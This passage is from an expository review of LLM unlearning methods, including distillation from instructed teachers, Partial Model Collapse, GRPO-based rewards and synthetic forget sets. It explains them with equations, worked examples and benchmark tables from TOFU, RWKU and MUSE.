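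The instruction also has to suit the way people will use the model. When Zhong and colleagues asked for continuations of passages instead of answers to questions, DUET lowered the overlap with the books from 26.48 to 7.14 but also reduced the retain score from 65.75 to 55.26. A version trained on statements, with an instruction about continuing text, had an overlap of 1.58 and a retain score of 67.19.

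Using several instructions at once did not help. Averaging the logits of three teachers, each given a differently worded ban, produced a Harry Potter score of 9.77, about twice the score with one teacher.

### Learning from the student's own answers

DUET relies on the first token to determine the direction of the whole answer. Extending the training to every token didn't improve forgetting and lowered the MMLU score to 55.86. But Zhong and colleagues took the additional tokens from the teacher's answers, which are mostly refusals, so the training never covers how the student should continue once it has started to reveal the fact.

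On-policy training uses text the student has just written. In on-policy self-distillation, the student answers a question without the instruction. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, gets the question, the instruction and the student's answer so far, and computes a next-token distribution at every position. Training then moves the student's distributions towards the teacher's. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* to train the effects of useful prompts into a model.

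The source of the training text can make a large difference. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUSE*, tested this by training LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, to forget invented people. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 59.2% to 11.2% when it trained on its own answers, but only to 57.0% when it trained on fixed answers.

Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, applied on-policy self-distillation to text models. If $\pi_T$ is the frozen teacher and T the length of the student's answer y, their loss on forget questions is

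$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The loss on retain questions is the same without the instruction c, so there the teacher simply shows how the model behaved before.

### Why the teacher's correction fades

One of Pang and colleagues' examples is a TOFU question about the birthplace of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. With the instruction, the teacher refuses to answer. But in on-policy training, the teacher has to continue whatever the student has written. If the student has written "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in", then "Kuwait" is by far the most natural next word, and the instruction hardly makes it less likely, because the half-finished sentence is strong evidence that an answer is under way. The correction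 is therefore large at the first token and small afterwards, when the student gets to the birthplace.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, 2026) found the same problem in models that take images. Their teacher tended to complete a name the student was meant to forget once the student had written part of it, so distillation could teach the name again. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar weakness outside unlearning. In two tests, a teacher with extra information predicted the right next token about 80% of the time after correct text, but only 3.0% and 6.5% after text from an untrained student.

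Pang and colleagues measure the problem with a score they call the Supervision Signal. They take answers in which the original model reveals the fact, and compare the probability of each token with and without the instruction:

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$$SS(s, e) = -\frac{1}{e - s + 1}\sum_{t=s}^{e} \Delta_t$$

$SS_1$ covers the whole answer and $SS_{0.5}$ covers the second half. The paper calls a teacher good if both scores average more than 1 over the forget set. A score of 1 means that the instruction reduces the probability of a typical token to about 37% of its value without the instruction.

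Here is an invented example with a four-token answer and two teachers, one of which has had extra training:

| Token | Probability without instruction | Untrained teacher, with instruction | Trained teacher, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| writes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| historical | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| fiction | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| $SS_1$ | | 1.81 | 3.88 |
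| $SS_{0.5}$ | | 0.08 | 2.97 |

The untrained teacher passes when scored on the whole answer because it makes one very large correction at the start. Its score for the second half shows that it would still let the student write "historical fiction". The Supervision Signal measures only how strongly the teacher opposes the student's words. A teacher that answered with gibberish could score just as well, so evaluators also have to check what the teacher would write instead.

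### Do written refusals come back?

Pang and colleagues use a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning to train a weak teacher to keep refusing under the instruction. This reintroduces written refusals. The instructions also specify a refusal, such as "I don't know" for RWKU. But one sentence covers a whole benchmark, so nobody has to write a separate replacement for every fact.

Undesirable responses come back too, though usually in a harmless form:

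| Benchmark | Data for fine-tuning the teacher | Forget data for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 20 questions about invented people, with invented answers | TOFU's forget set |
| RWKU | 240 questions about invented people, with invented answers | Questions and answers that GPT-5.6-Luna wrote about each person |
| MUSE, news | 100 records from the benchmark's source data | Openings of news articles |

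The invented people for TOFU and RWKU are different from the people to be forgotten, so the fine-tuning needs no real secrets. For MUSE, however, Pang and colleagues used real text from the forget set. In half of the teacher's forget examples, they put up to 20 tokens of the article's true continuation before the refusal, so that the teacher would learn to stop partway through a leak.

Chen and colleagues' repair needs the answers even more directly, because it requires a list of the forgotten names to remove from the teacher's distribution before the student copies it. Their model's accuracy on questions about forgotten people was 16.67% without this step and 5.00% with it.

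After fine-tuning alone, Llama 2's answers still had an overlap of 0.93 with the correct TOFU answers it was meant to forget. Distillation reduced the overlap to 0.003. Fine-tuning therefore prepares the teacher but causes little of the forgetting.

### The direction of the KL divergence

The loss above uses forward KL, with the teacher's distribution first. Pang and colleagues' main experiments used reverse KL, with the student's first. If $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, a step of gradient descent pushes the student's logit for token k by an amount proportional to

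$$\text{forward: } p_T(k) - p_S(k)$$

$$\text{reverse: } p_S(k)\left[D_{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) - \log\frac{p_S(k)}{p_T(k)}\right]$$

Suppose the answer can start only with "Carmen" or "I". The student gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9. Forward KL pushes the logit of "I" up by 0.899. Reverse KL pushes it up by only 0.009, because the formula multiplies the push by the student's small probability for "I". If the teacher's correction is strong only at the first token, reverse KL can lose most of it.

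Pang and colleagues' results on two TOFU authors fit this explanation. The scores are the overlap with the answers to be forgotten:

| Teacher | KL | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | reverse | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Fine-tuned | forward | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Not fine-tuned | reverse | 0.736 | 0.554 |
| Not fine-tuned | forward | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| Not fine-tuned, first token only | forward | 0.449 | 0.288 |

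With forward KL, the models mostly stopped giving the answers even though nobody had fine-tuned the teacher. A developer could therefore do without the invented answers, though utility was lower than with the full method. Qwen3's utility was 0.54 in that run, compared with 0.64 after the full method and 0.63 before unlearning. For Llama 2, the figures were 0.63, 0.69 and 0.62.

Training on the first token alone worked badly here, although it worked well for DUET. The models differ in how firmly they had memorised the answers. Before unlearning, Llama 2's TOFU answers had an overlap of 0.985 with the originals, compared with about 0.40 for DUET's model on Harry Potter. The losses also differ, and nobody has tested both on the same model, so it is too early to say that the first token is enough in general.

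### Results of LEAF-OPD

On TOFU, the method almost completely stops the model from giving the correct answers, but it doesn't make the model resemble a retrained one. The retrained Llama 2's answers have an overlap of 0.41 with the correct answers because its guesses share many ordinary words with them, whereas a refusal shares hardly any. Forget quality, which measures resemblance to the retrained model, was 0.014 for Llama 2 after unlearning two authors, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.097 for Qwen3. After unlearning 20 authors, Llama 2's forget quality was 9 × 10⁻¹⁸, though its utility stayed high at 0.68. NPO had a forget quality of 0.007 in the same comparison, but its utility was only 0.19.

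On RWKU, the score for forgotten people fell from 76.9 to 16.0, and the score for neighbouring facts fell from 87.6 to 77.1. NPO scored about the same on neighbouring facts, at 75.1, but only reduced the score for forgotten people to 40.3. The best reward-based method scored 24.2 on forgotten people and 74.1 on neighbouring facts.

News articles were harder:

| MUSE, news | Before | LEAF-OPD | Retrained |
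|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of forgotten articles | 58.4 | 5.2 | 20.8 |
| Knowledge from forgotten articles | 63.9 | 25.6 | 33.1 |
| Knowledge from retained articles | 55.2 | 32.5 | 55.0 |

Pang and colleagues report that LEAF-OPD had the best retention among the methods that forget at least as much as a retrained model. But it beat the next-best method by only 0.7 points and lost about 40% of the knowledge it should have kept. DiPO kept nearly all of that knowledge but removed much less of what it was supposed to forget.

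Retain data is essential. Without it, Qwen3's utility on TOFU fell to 0.017. Training took 20 minutes on Qwen3, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for methods that use fixed answers, because the student has to generate new answers.

### Who decides what the instruction covers?

In DUET, the teacher gets the same instruction before every question, so it has to judge which questions are about Harry Potter. LEAF-OPD's instructions for TOFU and MUSE state that the question or passage "belongs to the FORGET set", without describing a subject. A developer has already sorted the questions, and the student has to learn from the examples what they have in common. Of LEAF-OPD's instructions, only the one for RWKU names the person to forget.

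The fall in retained knowledge on MUSE may be partly due to the similarity of the articles. The forgotten and retained ones are all BBC news, with no obvious difference in subject, so it is hard for a model to learn where to stop refusing. Zhong, Liu and Zhu explicitly restrict their method to concepts that an instruction can describe, and exclude individual entries like those in TOFU.

Even a clear description leaves some doubt about what it covers. Zhong, Liu and Zhu warn that a model trained to forget Harry Potter may also refuse questions about *Fantastic Beasts*, a related series. They had a language model write questions about neighbouring subjects and included these in training as examples of what to keep, but somebody still has to decide which subjects count as neighbours. Ding and colleagues likewise list having to design separate instructions for each task as a limitation of their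 method.

A description has one clear advantage over a list of bad answers, because an instruction to forget everything about Carmen Montenegro also covers facts that nobody thought to list. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, facts that a deletion request left out survived about as well as facts about other people. The RWKU result suggests that a description can work in practice, since GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the training questions and was told not to copy or paraphrase any benchmark. But those questions were about celebrities, whom GPT-5.6-Luna already knew about. For a private person, the instruction is still easy to write, but whoever writes the training questions has to know enough about that person to ask the right ones.

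## Can a model forget by training on its own sampled answers?

LEAF-OPD trains on the student's own answers, but it needs an instructed teacher to correct them. Partial Model Collapse (PMC), a method from Scholten and colleagues, doesn't use a teacher. The model answers a sensitive question several times, one answer is selected using a simple score, and the model trains on it in the ordinary way. A developer has to supply the questions, but not the true answers or any refusals.

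### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Suppose a model names romance as Montenegro's genre one third of the time, and someone fits a new model to three answers sampled from it. With probability (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30, none of the three mentions romance. The new model then gives romance a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. Repeating this process eventually leaves only one answer.

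Developers normally try to prevent collapse, for example by mixing in the original data. Scholten and colleagues cause it deliberately, but only for the forget-set questions. Ordinary training on the retain set protects everything else, so the collapse is partial.

Random collapse would be useless for unlearning, because the chance that an answer is the only one left equals its starting probability. If "historical" starts at 0.81, there is an 81% chance that the model will collapse to it. PMC therefore uses a reward to determine which answers remain.

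### One round of PMC

For each forget-set question, PMC repeats these steps:

1. Sample several answers from the current model.
2. Compare each one with the original model's greedy answer, which is the answer the model gave before unlearning when it always chose the most likely next token. The less the two overlap, the higher the reward.
3. Keep the answer with the highest reward, or the first one drawn if there is a tie.
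4. Train the model to make that answer more likely.

The reward is 1 minus ROUGE-L. In its recall form, ROUGE-L is the length of the longest series of words that the sampled and original answers contain in the same order, divided by the length of the original answer. Suppose the original answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction", which has ten words. A sample that ends in "romance" instead of "historical fiction" shares eight of them and gets a reward of 0.2, while "I do not know" shares none and gets a reward of 1.

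If $\hat y$ is the answer PMC keeps for question x, and λ sets the weight of the retain set $D_r$, the loss is

$$L_{PMC}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\ell(x, y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\ell(x, \hat y)\right], \qquad \ell(x, y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Both terms are ordinary training losses, so unlike gradient ascent, neither pushes a probability down without limit. The original answer becomes less likely only because other answers become more likely.

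### Why selection makes the model forget

Suppose that 10% of the model's answers to a question don't leak the fact, and that PMC draws two answers and always keeps a non-leaking one if there is one. It keeps a leaking answer only if both samples leak. If p is the probability of a non-leaking answer, the next model's probability is therefore 1 − (1 − p)²:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
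| Two samples | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Five samples | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any number, starting at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scholten and colleagues prove a more general version. In the theorem, PMC chooses among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r}$, where r is the reward (the Bradley-Terry model again). The theorem assumes that:

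- the reward has an upper limit r\*, and the original model gives answers with this reward a probability above zero
- no question belongs to both the forget set and the retain set
- training reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers perfectly, which would take unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution.

Then the average of $e^{r}$ over the model's answers to a forget question approaches $e^{r^*}$ and the variance of $e^{r}$ approaches zero, so the model ends up giving only answers with the highest reward.

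The proof uses a formula for how one round changes the probability of an answer y:

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

The $y_i$ are the other samples. If y has the highest possible reward, none of the n terms in the denominator can be larger than $e^{r(y)}$, so the fraction is at least 1. It is greater than 1 if any other sample has a lower reward. The best answers therefore keep gaining probability until no others are left.

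The theorem assumes there are no sampling errors, which are what cause ordinary model collapse. In theory, then, the model changes only through selection among its samples, and training on one sample per round would change nothing. Yet in Scholten and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters eventually collapsed even with a single sample per round. In real training, evidently, both selection and sampling errors contribute to collapse.

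In practice, good answers must also be likely enough to appear in the samples, which is a stricter condition than having a probability above zero. If only one answer in a thousand is good, five samples will include a good one about 0.5% of the time. Phi-1.5 reached the highest reward only with at least ten samples per question, and with ten it took until the eighth epoch. With fewer, it settled on answers with lower rewards.

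The sampling method can even make a good answer impossible. Scholten and colleagues mostly used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. If "historical" has a probability of 0.97, no other genre can appear at that position. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and brings the alternatives back. At a temperature of 1.5, the 0.97 falls to about 0.91 if a single other token holds the rest, so that token can be sampled. In their tests, higher temperatures improved forgetting, but above 1.5 the model became less useful.

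### Results on TOFU

Scholten and colleagues tried to make three models forget 20 TOFU authors. They tested 100 combinations of settings for each method, with five random seeds for Phi-1.5 and Llama 3.2 but only one for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. PMC balanced forgetting and utility better than gradient ascent, refusal training and SimNPO on all three models. It also beat NPO and DPO, which Scholten and colleagues tested only on the two smaller models.

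However, the comparison favours PMC, because none of the other methods trained on a quantity so close to the forgetting score. That score depends on the overlap between the model's greedy answers and TOFU's true answers, again measured with ROUGE-L. Before unlearning, the models' answers had an overlap of 0.92 to 0.99 with the true ones, so PMC's reward for moving away from the original answer is almost the same as the test score, at least for questions in their original wording. Rephrased questions also counted towards the score.

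The forgetting score also doesn't measure whether an answer makes sense. Scholten and colleagues report that the unlearned models' answers to forget questions mostly fell into three groups: invented facts, gibberish, and refusals such as "The answer is not available". The refusals are surprising because the reward includes no term for refusing. They may be among the most likely answers that share few words with the original.

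Llama 3.2 often collapsed to blank answers, which also get the full reward. Yao and colleagues had seen gradient ascent produce blank replies too, but with that method the damage could spread to normal questions. Scholten and colleagues found blanks only for the forget questions and their paraphrases. Blanks are a good result if the purpose is to hide a private fact, but not if it is to match a model retrained without that fact, which would guess.

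PMC did little damage to general abilities. On MMLU, Llama 3.2 scored 59.2%, compared with 60.4% before any TOFU training, and Gemma 3 scored 69.3%, compared with 71.5%. Phi-1.5 lost more on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, falling from 76.2% to 68.9%. Some of these losses may come from the initial fine-tuning on TOFU. Utility dropped sharply in the epoch when the answers collapsed, then recovered quickly, so a developer who stopped training during the drop would get a worse model.

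On one H200 GPU, 20 epochs took about 40 minutes for Phi-1.5 and 20 minutes for Llama 3.2, which was faster partly because blank answers take almost no time to generate. Ten epochs took about 200 minutes for Gemma 3. PMC was slower than the other methods on Phi-1.5 and about as fast on the two larger models.

Scholten and colleagues also ran a small test on MUSE's news articles. The model generated several continuations of the start of a sentence, and PMC trained on the one that differed most from the original model's. The balance between forgetting and utility improved, but they draw no conclusions from this result because they consider the benchmark's evaluation inadequate. The sentence openings come from the articles to be forgotten, so this version needs text from those articles.

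### A label that the model wrote

PMC never trains on the true answer, but its reward depends on the original model's greedy answer. If the model has memorised someone's address, the greedy answer contains that address. The greedy answer then serves as an undesirable response, except that it is generated by the model and PMC uses it only to choose between samples.

This still has practical advantages. Nobody has to find out the address, and the developer can generate it again from a copy of the original model instead of storing it in a data set. The label also matches what the model would say. But Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that PMC's early samples can contain the address too, and argue that the model quickly moves away from such answers.

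If a model's greedy answer is wrong, PMC could train the model to give the fact it was supposed to forget. Suppose the greedy answer is "She writes romance novels", but the model sometimes gives the correct reply, "Historical fiction". The correct reply shares no words with the greedy answer, so it gets a reward of 1. The TOFU experiments can't show how often this happens, because the models could answer nearly all the questions correctly before unlearning. It could matter for facts that a model has only half learned.

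Scholten and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no reference answer. It uses self-BLEU, a measure of how much one sample overlaps with the others, and favours the sample that overlaps least. In one experiment with Llama 3.2, this reward preserved more utility. The facts appeared to be gone from the resulting answers when they read them, but they say a proper test would need a judge model. This reward would remove the self-written label, but it doesn't distinguish unusual answers that hide the fact from those that reveal it.

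### Learning from the losing answers too

PMC trains on the best sample and ignores the rest. Reinforcement learning uses all of them. Several unlearning methods rely on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training models on mathematics. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

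$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while a KL penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy. With four answers and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If all four rewards are 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Like PMC, GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes gives.

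### RULE

In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) deal with this by teaching the model to refuse before reinforcement learning begins, fine-tuning it on forget-set questions paired with written refusals. The model then starts refusing similar questions that it should answer, so they also use GPT-4o-mini to create boundary questions, for example by replacing Stephen King with J.K. Rowling.

On forget questions, an answer earns half a point for matching a refusal template and half a point for naming the person concerned. On boundary questions, it earns half a point for not refusing and half a point for being similar enough to the original model's answer. The original model's answers act as retain labels, but nobody has to write an undesirable response.

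Zhang and colleagues tested RULE on RWKU with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and removed or replaced its parts in turn:

| Method | Forgotten people (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| Without refusal fine-tuning | 71.4 | 85.2 |
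| With an instruction to forget instead | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| With boundary questions about an unrelated person | 19.9 | 23.6 |

Without the written refusals, RULE makes the model forget almost nothing. An instruction during sampling only partly replaces these refusals. The boundary questions matter just as much, because without closely matched ones the model also forgets most of the neighbouring facts.

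RULE's answers to forget questions also scored 89.1 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 34.0 for NPO, which often produced unreadable text. The score combines an automatic judge's ratings of readability, helpfulness and truthfulness. Fluent refusals, which RULE trains the model to write, score well on this measure.

### PURGE and its list of entities

*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) presents PURGE, a method that doesn't require refusals. The model first answers RWKU's training questions about a person. GPT-4 then searches the answers for names and concepts that describe the person, the researchers check the results by hand, and the 50 most descriptive ones become a list of forbidden entities. During GRPO training, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of these entities and 0 otherwise.

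The list takes the place of complete undesirable responses and is similar to the marks on sensitive words in earlier methods. GPT-4 works from the model's own answers, so the list reflects what the model says about the person. But a fact that never comes up in those answers may be missing from the list, and Zaradoukas and colleagues warn that missing concepts can lead to incomplete forgetting.

The rewards in PMC, RULE and PURGE differ a good deal on the same answers. Suppose someone asks about Stephen King's first published novel, and the original model's answer is "The first novel that Stephen King published was Carrie". If PURGE's list contains King's name and the titles of the novels, the rewards are:

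| Answer | PMC | RULE | PURGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first novel that Stephen King published was Carrie | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Carrie | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| The first novel that Stephen King published was Misery | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It is about a bullied girl with telekinesis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I know nothing about Stephen King | 0.78 | 1 | 0 |
| Sorry, I can't help | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (blank) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

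PMC rewards the single word "Carrie" more than a refusal that names King, because its reward measures only overlap in wording. PURGE detects the title but not the description of the plot. RULE gives a complete leak that names King the same score as a refusal that doesn't name him. This is probably also why RULE needs the written refusals. A model that never refuses gets half a point for every ordinary answer that mentions King, so GRPO has few differences in reward to learn from.

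On RWKU, Zaradoukas and colleagues compared PURGE with NPO using Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters:

| Probe | Before | PURGE | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, fill in the blank | 0.483 | 0.428 | 0.296 |
| Forgotten people, questions | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.257 |
| Forgotten people, adversarial | 0.601 | 0.481 | 0.369 |
| Neighbouring facts, fill in the blank | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.431 |
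| Neighbouring facts, questions | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.457 |

PURGE barely affected neighbouring facts, but it forgot much less than NPO. Zaradoukas and colleagues emphasise that PURGE's forget data is about 22 times smaller than the 298,067 tokens per person that NPO used. This comparison excludes the many answers the model has to generate during PURGE training.

PURGE's theoretical guarantees are fairly weak. In the version described as realistic, the theorem only ensures that the model will eventually leak no more than it did originally. Another theorem limits the change in any utility score between 0 and 1 to $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, where the KL divergence compares the new model with the original. The measured divergence was about 0.05, which gives a limit of 0.16. But PURGE tracks this divergence on questions about the person to be forgotten, so the limit doesn't automatically hold for other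 questions.

### Partial credit

With a reward of 0 or 1, an answer with one forbidden entity scores the same as an answer with ten. If every answer in a group contains at least one, the rewards are all equal and GRPO gets no training signal. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests two rewards that give partial credit.

The exponential reward is $e^{-m/\tau}$, where m is the number of times forbidden entities occur in the answer. With τ at 0.5, which worked best, one occurrence gives a reward of 0.14 and two give 0.02. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even small differences in reward can produce useful advantages.

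The other reward also considers how important each entity is. It links entities with similar meanings in a network and runs PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, starting from the person's name. Entities closely connected to that name get larger weights. The reward is 1 minus the total weight of the entities in the answer, with a minimum of 0. For example, an answer with two peripheral entities weighted 0.1 each gets a reward of 0.8, while an answer with two central entities weighted 0.9 each gets 0.

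The researchers trained Phi-3 Mini to forget 20 people, one at a time, for 1,500 steps each:

| Reward | Forgotten, fill in the blank | Forgotten, questions | Forgotten, adversarial | Neighbouring, fill in the blank | Neighbouring, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 | 0.604 | 0.537 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 | 0.474 | 0.495 |
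| PageRank | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.473 | 0.498 |

According to the abstract, both new rewards consistently outperform the simple one, but the exponential reward finished slightly worse on all three forgetting scores. PageRank's final advantage is small compared with the variation between people (standard deviations mostly between 0.14 and 0.21). Its clearest benefit is speed. After 500 steps it had reduced the forgetting scores by an average of 37.1%, a reduction that took about 1,500 steps with the simple reward.

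All three rewards also lowered the fill-in-the-blank score for neighbouring facts by more than a fifth. These figures can't be combined with the earlier PURGE results, because the original Phi-3 Mini scored differently in the two sets of experiments (0.657 and 0.483 on the first probe).

### Reusing failed answers

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, and GRPO normally discards them after a single update. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that RULE soon earns high rewards on some questions, while its rewards on others stay low throughout training. Their extension, ReRULE, stores groups of answers whose average reward is below a threshold and trains on them again later, alongside new answers.

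The stored answers come from an older version of the model, so ReRULE weights each one by its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. ReRULE limits these weights to keep unusual answers from dominating. A stored group can help only if its rewards differ, because a group of answers that all fail with the same reward has no advantages to learn from.

The extra training costs little. On four A800 graphics processors, the time rose from 21.2 to 22.3 hours for RWKU, from 6.8 to 7.1 hours for MUSE's Harry Potter books and from 1.8 to 2.0 hours for two TOFU authors. The benefits varied:

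| Benchmark | Measure | RULE | ReRULE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | Forgotten people (lower is better) | 27.7 | 24.2 |
| RWKU | Neighbouring facts | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| RWKU | Naturalness | 89.1 | 82.1 |
| MUSE, books | Knowledge to forget (lower is better) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| MUSE, books | Knowledge to retain | 46.3 | 56.2 |
| TOFU | Forget quality | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| TOFU | Utility | 0.615 | 0.608 |

The large gain on the books comes from choosing the difficult questions. When Pang and colleagues stored random groups instead, the retained knowledge stayed at 46.3. They say replay didn't help on TOFU because TOFU has fewer difficult questions.

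Hu and colleagues measured 66.9 for the original model on the books, and by that standard ReRULE, with a score of 56.2, still lost a substantial amount of knowledge. Pang and colleagues list only 55.2 for the original model, which would make 56.2 a full recovery. But they may have used the wrong row, because all three scores they give for that model are identical to the ones in the LEAF-OPD experiments on MUSE's news articles.

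On RWKU, LEAF-OPD outperformed ReRULE, a reward-based method, on both forgetting and retention of neighbouring facts. One likely reason is that LEAF-OPD's teacher gives a full distribution at every token, while a reward is one number for a whole answer. LEAF-OPD was also quicker on TOFU, taking 20 minutes, though the two methods were run on different models and possibly different hardware.

### Training away from confident answers

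A model's own samples can also show what else it should forget. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li and colleagues define a model's beliefs as the answers to which it gives high probability. Their BS-T method, described earlier with DiPO, works on individual tokens to counter NPO's shift towards paraphrases. Their other method, BS-S, works on complete answers.

BS-S samples several high-probability answers to each forget question and adds them to the forget set. If $\hat D_f$ is the set of sampled answers and L is any unlearning loss, such as gradient ascent, the total is

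$$L_{BS\text{-}S} = (1 - \lambda)\,L(D_f) + \lambda\,L(\hat D_f)$$

If the labelled answer is "She writes historical fiction" and the model also tends to generate "Her novels are set in the past", training makes both less likely. The developer can sample the answers once before training or resample them during training. Resampling takes more compute, but the new samples can include paraphrases that become likely only after unlearning starts.

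Li and colleagues tested this on TOFU with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using a score that combines forgetting and utility:

| Authors to forget | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The sampled answers help most when there are 10 authors to forget. With 20, NPO is already close to the retrained model, so there is little left to gain. On WMDP, BS-S lowered accuracy to 26% on biology and 27% on cybersecurity while keeping 54% on MMLU. RMU, the best older method, reached 29%, 27% and 55%, so the improvement is small.

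PMC trains towards the model's samples, whereas BS-S trains against them and still uses the labelled answer. Setting λ to 1 in BS-S would remove that answer from the loss and leave only text that the model wrote. Jin and colleagues had already tested gradient ascent on RWKU using only such text.

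## Where does forget data come from when nobody can supply it?

RWKU gives researchers only a person's name, so Jin and colleagues had the original model write the text to be forgotten. Several groups have since built full pipelines in which the developer names a subject, such as a person or a type of personal data, and language models produce the forget set. Most of these pipelines then apply standard methods such as gradient ascent, NPO or RMU, so they still train against undesirable responses, but nobody has to collect them.

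### Textbooks about a subject

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates a forget set from the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini divides the subject into 10 areas and lists 20 points about each area for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. It then writes five textbook chapters about each of the 800 points. Zhu and colleagues split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest as the forget set. The retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text.

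They compared the textbooks with real forget sets, using Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods (RMU and two others, RR and ELM). Their score combines forgetting and general ability:

$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2}S_f + \tfrac{1}{2}S_r$$

$S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on questions about the subject, and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests. In one run with the expert-made set, Mistral's accuracy on biosecurity fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, a change of −54%, and its general ability changed by −5%, so U was 24.5. Averaged over the six combinations of model and method, the scores were:

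| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-made set, or excerpts from the novels | 22.5 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Synthetic textbooks | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Existing texts that GPT-4o-mini selected | 14.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed | 8.7 | 14.1 | – |

Zhu and colleagues describe the textbooks as comparable to the expert-made sets. This overstates the textbooks' results for biosecurity, where the expert-made set scored higher in five of the six combinations. With RMU on Llama 3, the textbooks lowered the model's accuracy from 71.0% to 49.2%, while the expert-made set lowered it to 27.8%.

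On cybersecurity, the textbooks lead only because of a single run in which the expert-made set ruined Mistral's arithmetic. Without that run, the expert-made set averages 17.6 and the textbooks average 16.8. Hu and colleagues also estimate that the expert-made set's documents cover few of the test questions, which makes it a fairly weak baseline here.

The published figures for Harry Potter, which looks like the most impressive result, contain errors. In two of the six combinations, the excerpts and the textbooks have identical test results but different overall scores. In a third, the excerpts' overall score implies a much larger loss of general ability than the reported test results do. The other three combinations still favour the textbooks, which scored 22.9, 31.5 and 33.4, compared with 7.8, 8.7 and 29.4 for the excerpts. One likely reason is that the test consists of multiple-choice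 questions about the story. A textbook states such facts directly, while much of a novel is ordinary prose that a model needs for other purposes. The test doesn't show whether the model can still recite the novels, which matters more for copyright.

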